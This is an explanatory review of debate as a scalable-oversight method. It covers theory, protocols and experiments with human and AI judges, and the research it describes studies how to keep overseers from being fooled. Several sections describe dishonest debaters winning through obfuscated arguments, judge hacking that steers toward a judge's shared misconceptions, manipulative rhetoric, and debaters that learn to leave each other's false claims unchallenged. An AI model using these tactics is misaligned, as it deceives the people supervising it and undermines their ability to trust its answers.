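They arrived at this idea by asking how much help a human supervisor needs. For an easy task, a person can show the system what to do. For a harder one, such as making a robot do a backflip, the person can't demonstrate it but can tell a good attempt from a bad one, which is all RLHF requires. For some tasks, though, a person can't recognise a bad answer until someone points out the flaw. That criticism may itself be mistaken, so someone has to be able to reply to it, and the reply may be mistaken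 too. A debate lets this exchange continue until it reaches a statement that the person can judge.

### The rules of the game

Both agents receive the same question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning one agent's gain is the other's loss, so an agent never benefits from letting its opponent mislead the judge. Neither agent has to lie, and both may give the same answer.

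In an example by Irving and colleagues, two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent has no further reply that could change the judge's mind, and an agent that switches to a new answer halfway through loses. Neither agent lists every relevant factor, such as the beaches or the weather.

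The agents would learn by self-play, the method that produced superhuman Go programs. Copies of one model take both sides, and training makes the winning side's behaviour more likely. As in RLHF, a reward model can learn to predict the human verdicts and judge most of the training debates. After training, developers can use the agent's opening answer without a debate.

The proposal rests on the conjecture that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, honesty is the winning strategy, and self-play should lead both agents to it. A liar's job is harder in that it has to defend every part of its story, while its opponent needs only one flaw. But the opponent has to find that flaw and make the judge understand it. Irving and colleagues treated the conjecture as a hypothesis to test.

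### How one disputed step can settle a long argument

Suppose the agents have to count the prime numbers from 0 to 15. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice answers seven. In the debate that Irving and colleagues describe for this kind of problem, she has to split the range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts must add up to her total, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks the half he disputes, and Alice splits it again.

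| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 0 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5 and decides for Bob. The judge has to check only this and a little addition. With about a million numbers, the same debate would take 20 rounds and still end with a single number. If Alice had given the right total, she could have answered truthfully at every split, and Bob would have ended up disputing a true claim.

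The complete argument for a count is a tree with a branch for every number, and the debate follows only one path through it. That path is good evidence about the whole tree only if both agents play well. If Bob had disputed the range 0–7 in the first round, Alice could have defended her count of four, which was true, and won even though her total was false.

### What the complexity result says

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to describe how far debate could extend the range of questions a judge can decide. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question, such as the square or the cube. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than such a power, even if the time needed grows exponentially. The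 class includes counting primes up to a very large number and finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

"AI safety via debate" proves that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who will reach the right answer if both agents debate optimally. The proof starts with a judge working alone, who can answer only questions solvable in polynomial time. If one agent supplies a solution, the judge only has to check it, which extends the range to a larger class called NP. If an opponent may reply, the question becomes whether the first agent has a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further round adds another such layer, and a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the length of the question is enough for all of PSPACE.

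The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge that is a fixed algorithm with no prejudices or lapses of attention. Irving and colleagues called it an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They valued it for suggesting that the judge's ability need not limit what a trained system can do.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels, and the judge then chose between the two digits. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, but they could choose pixels that gave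 a misleading impression.

The researchers had trained the judge to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. The table compares the judge's accuracy on random pixels with the honest debater's win rate.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar may change its story | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

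The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if it won any of them, so the last column is not inflated by the judge having only two digits to choose from. Making the liar commit to a digit at the start was crucial, because the honest debater could then reveal the pixels that best ruled out that digit.

Most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A liar could easily persuade the judge that a 5 was an 8, for example. The honest debater could lose because the rules let debaters reveal only pixels that were part of the written digit, so it had no way to show an empty spot where an 8 would have had a line.

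These results show that honest debaters can have an advantage when the evidence can't be faked, but little can be inferred from them about arguments in words. The debaters also chose each pixel after trying thousands of continuations on the judge, which nobody could do with a human judge. The experiment had no consultancy condition, in which a single debater, honest or not, reveals all the pixels, so it doesn't isolate what the opponent contributed.

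### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob knew which half to dispute because he could count the primes himself. If the range ran to numbers hundreds of digits long, no agent could finish the count, and Bob could no longer reliably pick the false half. The 2018 theorem avoids this problem by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power, which real systems don't have.

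The same problem arose in debates between people about physics questions, which Barnes and Christiano reported on in *Debate update* in 2020. They had already found and closed several loopholes. For instance, dishonest debaters had made ambiguous statements and later chosen whichever meaning suited them. The remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent can question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know what has been said since.

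They found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false conclusion, containing a fatal error that neither debater can locate. The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere.

In the proposal's simplest example, the question is whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring challenge, has any prime factors smaller than itself. It does, and the honest debater can prove this with a standard test that doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater picks a large number X and makes two claims.

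- RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

At least one of the two claims is false, because if both were true, the number would have no such factors. To know reliably which one to dispute, the honest debater would have to be able to factor the number, which is far harder than proving that factors exist. The dishonest debater can also claim that a step in the honest proof is wrong without knowing which.

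Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would fool a judge, who might notice that one argument depends on a much harder problem than the other. The physics debates worried them more, because honest and dishonest arguments looked alike. In the general strategy they describe, the dishonest debater picks a claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about an even chance of being true otherwise, then argues that this claim supports the answer. After many repetitions, some claims are almost certainly false, but each sounds like something an honest debater would say.

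Checking a few steps at random doesn't help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks ten of them will find the error 1% of the time. The judge can't reject all long arguments either, because honest ones are often long too. According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, the liar's strategy takes little computation but can force an honest opponent to solve a computationally intractable problem.

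Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified either way. For example, an expert may be right to trust a judgement based on long experience, but be unable to explain it in steps that a layperson could check.

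### Writing out every step

One way to avoid obfuscated arguments is to require a complete argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras assume that the task can be written as a procedure in which each step is either mechanical or a question for a person. One debater, Alice, carries out the procedure and records every result. The other, Bob, repeats the work and points to the earliest step where her record is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can always find an error if there is one, because he only needs to be able to follow the procedure.

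The debate is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. The honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem alone, even against a dishonest opponent with far more computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the procedure is. For a legal contract, the judge might need to read only a few sentences, whether it ran to ten pages or a thousand. The proof also covers judges whose answers vary at random, and that part was verified with the proof checker Lean.

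In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) used the same technique to study how much of a debate a judge has to read. Their measure, Debate Query Complexity, is the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) of the question and the transcript that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. For a computation made of s elementary logical operations, this number is at most log₂(s) + 3, so doubling the length of the computation raises the limit by one bit. If Alice writes out about a million operations, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which one Bob disputes, then three more for its two inputs and the result Alice claimed.

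Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length can decide every problem that debate can efficiently solve. The judge could not read much less, because an answer that depends on all n bits of a question requires reading at least log₂(n) bits. These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and they don't account for the time a person needs to understand the disputed step.

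In theory, then, the main obstacle is that Alice has to write everything out, not that human attention is limited. A model may reach an answer quickly by using concepts that people don't have, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version of its reasoning that people can check may be far too long for the model to produce. The agents would then have to break the problem into parts and explore only some of them, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

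### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this case in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One agent, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true, without having to say which is false. The prover then disputes an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

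The estimator can respond to an obfuscated argument by lowering all its estimates slightly. The dishonest prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, so it can't point out which estimate is wrong. The proof shows that an honest debater can win using about as much computation as its opponent.

The guarantee requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates must not change the conclusion. Otherwise the estimator could defeat honest arguments in the same way. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 independent true steps and the estimator gives each a probability of 99.9% instead of 100%, the conclusion's probability drops to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. An honest prover therefore needs more support than the conclusion strictly requires, such as several independent pieces of evidence for each claim.

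The protocol's developers acknowledge that it can't verify that the evidence is independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a post on an online forum, argues that a prover could offer pieces of evidence that look independent but share a hidden source of error. Five studies that all use one faulty data set would be an example. Its author doesn't work on debate and published the post to have specialists check the argument, so the post doesn't firmly establish the risk.

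*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the estimates with a simpler rule. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and states which are true. Bob can then either object that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or pick one of the smaller claims at random for the next round.

Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 published papers on a question support a certain statistical assumption, and names 66 that do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob then has at least a 26% chance of finding a false one by picking at random. If she had named only 50 papers, she could be wrong about the majority with just one false claim, and his chance of picking it could be as low as 2%. The rules let Bob reject an argument that a single false claim could undermine.

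The measure behind this rule is called fractional block sensitivity. Each smaller claim gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of the weights. With 66 supporting papers, it takes 17 errors to reverse the majority, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and the sensitivity is 3.9. With 50, each gets a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 50. If Bob picks claims in proportion to their weights, his chance of picking a false one is at least 1 divided by the sensitivity.

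The chances multiply across rounds. With a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in each debate, so he has a 99% chance of catching it at least once in about 300 repetitions. Each repetition ends with one human judgement, while checking every branch would take 99³, or nearly a million.

The 2026 protocol covers the same problems as prover-estimator debate but gives a stronger guarantee. The 2025 proof for prover-estimator debate shows that honesty wins on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on how Alice lies. In the 2026 protocol, honesty is each agent's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. Alice still has to know the correct answers to her smaller claims and find a robust enough way to divide the problem.

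Li and colleagues also proved that no debate of this kind can need substantially fewer judgements than theirs if the protocol treats human judgement as a black box, which answers questions but can't be inspected. This largely confirms what Barnes and Christiano concluded from their experiments. When an AI system can't write out the whole argument, debate can check a conclusion that holds despite several mistakes, but not a long argument in which every step must be correct. The opponent may not always be necessary, since *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops efficient protocols in which a single AI system convinces the judge.

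### When the judge makes predictable mistakes

In all of these protocols, the judge eventually has to answer a question. If the judge's errors are random, asking again or asking more people reduces them, but a vote can't correct a misconception that all the judges share.

A trained debater could learn to win by steering the argument towards such misconceptions, which is called judge hacking. In the prime-counting debate, suppose the judge firmly believes that 15 is prime. Alice then wins with her false total of seven, although Bob made no mistake. She needs only one predictable error that she can direct the argument to, even if the judge is right about every other number.

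Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce this risk. This summary of their argument comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). If only one of three jurors believes that 15 is prime, the other two outvote that juror. A dishonest debater would have to find a false claim that most of the jury accepts.

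The 2018 proposal already suggested majority votes among randomly chosen judges, partly because people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. In the newer analysis, the mix of jurors matters more than their number. The analysis leaves open how much weight to give a confident juror, whether jurors should discuss the case before voting, and whether people and AI models should serve together. Carro and colleagues have begun to test these choices, with mixed results.

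There is already evidence that human judges make systematic errors. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports that verdicts shifted 8.6 percentage points towards one side of a debate when that side used manipulative rhetoric such as needless jargon. The debaters were instructed to use these techniques, but a debater trained to win could discover more effective ones.

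### What a safety case would need

A well-designed debate and a reliable judge would not guarantee a safe system. In 2025, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues set out the remaining requirements as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A post about their work, *an alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, divides the argument into two parts.

The first part is that training rewards the right behaviour. Besides the debate itself, this requires good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and exploration guarantees, which are reasons to believe that the model tries enough different behaviour during training. If a model never attempts the argument that would expose a lie, the judge can't reward it, and two debaters could learn to leave each other's false claims unchallenged. Elasky and colleagues add that the safety case assumes convergence,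 meaning that training reaches the honest strategy the theory predicts. Irving and colleagues had worried about convergence in 2018, because agents that had both become honest might forget how to expose lies, and one of them could then start lying again and win for a while.

The second part is that the model keeps behaving well after deployment. A model can do well in training and still act differently in situations that training didn't cover. Buhl and colleagues therefore call for online training, in which debates keep correcting the model while it is in use. This limits how often the model misbehaves but can't prevent every failure, so they restrict the argument to low-stakes settings, where no single mistake is disastrous. Advice to a patient on warfarin would not qualify, because one wrong answer could be fatal before further training corrected the model.

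## Tests of whether a weaker judge learns the truth from a debate

The theory of judged debate assumes a judge who can settle the last disputed step correctly. Experimenters can test this by giving judges questions with known answers and counting how often they answer correctly. The debaters need some advantage over the judge, or the experiment doesn't test whether a weaker judge can supervise them. In the early experiments, the debaters had read a text that the judge had not. In more recent ones, they mostly have greater knowledge or skill.

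### Stories the judge had not read

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text argued for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it. Other people, who had not read the whole text, then chose between the answers, and the arguments didn't help them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but people still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

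Longer debates in which the judge could take part worked better. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science-fiction stories. Most readers got these questions wrong after 45 seconds with the text. Two debaters who had read the story defended different answers. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from the story, which the software highlighted to show they were genuine. The judge could ask questions, and after each round gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges.

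A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. After two extra rounds, a judge who gave the right answer an 80% probability scored −0.42, and one who gave it 20% scored −2.42. This scoring rewarded judges for stating what they believed. It also discouraged them from prolonging a debate until they had seen most of the story, and debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

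Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, in which a single person defended a randomly assigned answer. Judges scored −1.24 on average after consultancies, worse than the −1 they would have scored by skipping the conversation and saying 50%. Consultants assigned the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote that evidence.

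This advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less, often repeated itself, and was so bad at deceiving judges that adding an opponent helped little. In consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended a right one.

AI debaters soon did better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues again hid the text from the judge. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges further.

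### Why hidden information matters

If the judge can't see the text, a debater can help just by quoting the right sentence, such as the line about the antibiotic in the warfarin leaflet. If the judge has the leaflet and still can't tell whether the treatment is safe, another quotation won't help, and the arguments have to improve the judge's reasoning, which is harder.

Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of the earlier gains came from finding evidence rather than checking arguments. Kenton and colleagues tested this more broadly in 2024 with weaker AI judges on tasks including mathematics, code and logic. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and didn't consistently beat a judge answering alone. Debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker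 than the debaters or was the same model as them.

The hidden-text results are still useful for supervising an expert who has read far more than the judge has time for, but they are less useful for supervising one whose reasoning the judge can't follow.

### What people believed before and after

Carro and colleagues chose topics that most people know little about, rather than hiding information from the judges. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the human judges were non-experts recruited online. The ten topics were scientific and technical achievements, including controlled nuclear fusion, quantum computers, mirror-image molecules, lab-grown embryo models, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft. Each topic had ten narrower questions, and each question had one true and one false statement.

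Participants first chose between two general claims, such as that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements, for example about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so constrained an existing market, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and dropped the idea as unviable. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate, and chose again.

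Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. In the supersonic debate, one debater cited Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't work yet. In the consultancy condition, participants questioned a single copy of Claude, which defended one of the statements. That statement was false about half the time.

The study collected 507 human decisions across five conditions. The table shows the main results for individuals and two voting results that the researchers calculated afterwards.

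| Condition | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Majority vote after debate | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant, but the group started unusually low, and coin-flipping would match or beat its final score of 53 out of 92 about one time in eleven. The better evidence is that 19 of the 54 people who began with the wrong statement switched to the right one, while only four of the 38 who began with the right one abandoned it. After consultancy, people switched about as often in either direction (16 of 39 and 18 of 41).

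Consultancy, in which people heard a single persuasive expert, made them much more confident but no more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73, compared with 58 to 68 after a debate.

In the third condition, participants answered a different question on the same topic after the debate, to test whether what they had learned carried over. Their accuracy was almost the same as in the ordinary debate condition, but the range of uncertainty, 49% to 67%, includes the accuracy expected from guessing.

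### Several readers instead of one

For the voting results, Carro and colleagues grouped people who had separately read the same debate. Across the three conditions that supplied these people, 58.6% were right after the debate. The majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, about the same as the 62.8% expected from three independent judges with that accuracy. Weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence added two more correct groups out of 72, too few to show that weighting helps.

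Discussion among the readers did not improve their accuracy. In another condition, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. This fits the theoretical case for juries only if jurors vote before they confer. In the medical panels, too, the first votes were the most informative.

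Confident people were still more likely to be right after a debate. Across the debate and discussion conditions combined, 61.3% of people were right after reading the debate, compared with 74.0% of those who were at least 75% confident. An organisation could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest for another opinion, although about a quarter of the verdicts it accepted would be wrong.

### AI judges of the same debates

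By contrast, most of the AI judges could already answer the questions correctly. After debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, a statistically significant gain. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which narrowly missed significance (p = .068). It fell slightly more after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so the drop wasn't specific to debate. Two Gemini models and GPT-4o changed by about three points or less.

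Three small open models all did worse after debates, though only one of the declines was statistically significant. Google's Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. Much of the problem was that the models favored whichever argument came first. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second. A developer who tested it in only one order could conclude that debate was very helpful or very harmful, depending on the order.

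To get AI judges that started out wrong, the researchers instructed models to hold a false general belief. After the debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told the models to answer from the assigned point of view but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its view may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to recognize the better argument.

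Panels of AI judges did no better than the human discussion groups unless the AI judges differed from one another. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Some of that drop may come from the scoring, since the 4.1% of panels that failed to agree counted as wrong. Panels of seven judges drawn from several models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% by discussing the debate. Those judges also had different demographic personas, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the mix of models.

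Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is more promising with human supervisors than with weaker AI ones, but their evidence only partly supports this. The people had far more to learn than the models did, and the gap in ability between Claude Opus 4.5 and the stronger AI judges was small. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts in each field check them. The questions concerned single facts, not long chains of reasoning, and nobody had trained the debaters to exploit a judge's weaknesses.

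### A critic for code and puzzles

Elasky and colleagues studied a task closer to fine-tuning, in which an AI judge labels another model's answer as correct or incorrect. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle requires working out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, so again nothing was hidden from it.

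One agent, the proposer, wrote an answer. A critic, running on the same model, read it and said whether it agreed. The critic was free to agree, so it did not have to invent faults in good work. Both then made two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judged the answer. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defended the same answer without a critic.

Most proposed answers were correct, so a judge could score well on plain accuracy by approving everything. The researchers therefore used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. For each verdict, F1 is twice the number of times the judge rightly gave it, divided by the number of times the judge gave it plus the number of times it was the right verdict.

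Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge who approves all of them has an accuracy of 70%. The F1 is 140/170, or 82%, for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", so the macro-F1 is only 41%. A judge who approves 67 of the correct answers and rejects 15 of the 30 incorrect ones has a macro-F1 of 75%. If a critic helps that judge reject 23 of the incorrect answers instead of 15, the macro-F1 rises to 88%.

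The table shows by how much debate outperformed consultancy. The last column shows how often judges that reached the right verdict had done some of their own checking. Another model, Claude Opus, estimated this by reading a sample of the verdicts.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Debate's lead in macro-F1 | Judge checked, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judge Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
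| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, judge Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judge gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judge Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic told right answers from wrong ones better than the judge did when it saw only the answer, and the judge kept checking for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic was present, treating the critic's view as testimony to summarise.

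Most of the improvement came from catching wrong answers. With the Gemini models, the share of verdicts that approved a wrong answer fell from 18.3% to 8.3%. These errors are especially harmful in fine-tuning, because they reward the model for wrong answers.

Both conditions are plausible, but five pairings can't show which of them matters. In every pairing, either both were met or neither was, and the models that debate helped were also the more capable ones. The measure of checking relies on labels from a single AI reviewer, which no person verified.

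### How large the gain is

Some of the 14-point gain with the larger Qwen models came from an unusually weak consultancy baseline. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own test. With shorter instructions, the judge's macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 69.2 to 77.4, while its score after debate barely changed. Debate's lead fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more reliable figure. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with shorter instructions, so debate's leads in those experiments could also be too high.

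The critic helped a stronger judge less. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, debate led by 3.3 points with the original instructions. With the shorter ones, the lead was 1.9 points and no longer significant. Extra computation doesn't explain the gain on code, because adding a second consultant with its own answer didn't significantly help the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse.

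The rebuttals made no measurable difference. Where debate helped, a judge who saw only the answer and the critic's opening reached the same verdict as after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. With the Opus models, stopping after the critic's opening cut the cost from $1.55 to $0.76 per puzzle. The benefit in this experiment therefore came from a single independent criticism rather than an exchange of arguments, although replies could still matter when models train on debates.

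### A criticism checked and a criticism believed

In one programming problem, a program has to build a tree of linked points whose subtree sizes add up to a requested total. A subtree is a point and everything below it. With three points, the top one has a subtree of size 3 and the other two have subtrees of at least 1 each, so the total must be at least 5. The proposer's program rejected a request only if the total was smaller than the number of points, so it accepted an impossible total of 3.

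Without a critic, the judge retraced the examples in the problem, tried a tree of two points and approved the program. In the debate, the critic argued that *n* points need a total of at least 2*n* − 1. The judge worked out the minimum itself, then made up a test with three points and a requested total of 3. The program's tree had a total of 5, so the judge rejected the program. The critic's argument led the judge to check the minimum total, but the judge based its decision on its own test.

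Another case shows why a judge shouldn't simply believe a critic. The critic went through a correct program line by line but skipped an instruction that lowered a counter at the end of each loop. It concluded that the program would print −1, when the right answer was 3. The proposer pointed out the skipped instruction, but the critic repeated the same faulty calculation. A judge that took the critic's word would reject a correct program, but it could catch the error by following the counter, which drops from 3 to 1 to 0 before the program prints 3.

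A judge that doesn't check can also dismiss a sound objection. One critic warned that a program failed when its input was zero. The gpt-oss judge wrongly said that the program had a special rule for zero and approved it with 99% confidence. Checking doesn't prevent every mistake. In another debate, both agents rightly approved a program, but the judge rejected it over a bug that the preceding line of code made impossible.

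### Helping the agents agree

If judges struggle to choose between two skilled opponents, the agents could try to resolve their disagreement themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases such a procedure on human mediation. Two models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each looks for the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends. Each then reconsiders how likely the two answers are, and either keeps its own or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and then a weaker model reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

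The test used 620 expert-level questions that exactly one of two models had answered correctly. The judges, GPT-4o mini and Gemma-3-4B, averaged 19.6% accuracy on their own.

| What the judge received | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who did not interact | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| (For comparison: the stronger consultant's own answer) | 64.6% |

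One of the two proposed answers was always right, so picking at random would have scored 50%. The debates therefore did not help these judges choose. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 settings, but the size of its lead varied greatly with the models. It averaged 21.3 points with two open models, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, and 4.3 points with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were tested with judges of different strengths, the weakest judges did better with disagreement resolution and the stronger ones with debate.

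The judge, GPT-4o mini, accepted the agents' joint answer in 605 of 607 cases, so it had almost no influence on the outcome. The procedure works much like discussion-style debate with an approval step at the end. If the agents agree on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge will almost certainly approve it. Jiang and colleagues assume that the agents are generally trying to find the truth. This is reasonable for getting better answers from today's models, but judged debate was designed for agents that might not be. Anyone who could identify the stronger model in advance would also have done slightly better by accepting its first answer than by using the debate.

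### A doctor or an editor as the judge

None of these experiments used a doctor or a journal editor as the judge, so we can only infer how the results apply to them. The code and puzzle results suggest that doctors and editors should look for objections they can check. If an agent warns of a drug interaction and names the section of the leaflet, a doctor can confirm it in a minute. An editor can just as easily check a claim that a paper's abstract and main table give different sample sizes. Checking a claim that the paper isn't original may take hours of reading, and an editor without that time is likely to either believe the claim or ignore it.

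Readers outside their own specialty probably benefit most from a critic, since the critic's advantage shrank as the judge became more capable. But they are also the least able to check a technical objection. A general practitioner, for example, might benefit from a critic's warning about a drug interaction but not from a dispute about how to read a scan.

Readers would be wise to write down their own view before opening the debate. This takes little effort and shows afterwards whether a particular fact changed their mind or they only became more confident. If two or three editors read the same debate, they should record their verdicts before discussing it. A single confident AI report calls for more caution than a debate, because consultancy raised people's confidence the most without making them more accurate.

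A journal could also test a critic before relying on it. Editors could assess papers with planted errors, some with the critic's comments and some without. The test should include sound papers and a few false criticisms, to show whether the editors check the critic's comments.

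## Reinforcement learning with a critic and an AI judge

In the tests of judges described so far, the debaters followed instructions and were not trained on the verdicts. The 2018 proposal was to train debaters on the judge's verdicts, which creates the risk of judge hacking.

### Debaters trained on reading questions

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate. Two copies of Llama 3 8B debated a question about a story, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge could read only the passages of the story that they quoted. It was GPT-4 Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier debates. Before fine-tuning, it had agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only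 half the time.

During training, the model wrote two alternative speeches at each turn. Each speech's score was the judge's average confidence in the speaker's answer at the end of the debates that followed it. The researchers then trained the model with a variant of DPO that uses the size of the difference between the two scores, whereas ordinary DPO uses only which speech scored higher. If the speeches scored 80% and 60%, the training target was a 1 / (1 + e^(−7 × 0.2)) ≈ 80% preference for the higher-scoring one.

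The trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% before this training, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Consultants trained the same way also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate. The debaters nearly doubled the number of words they quoted from the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more.

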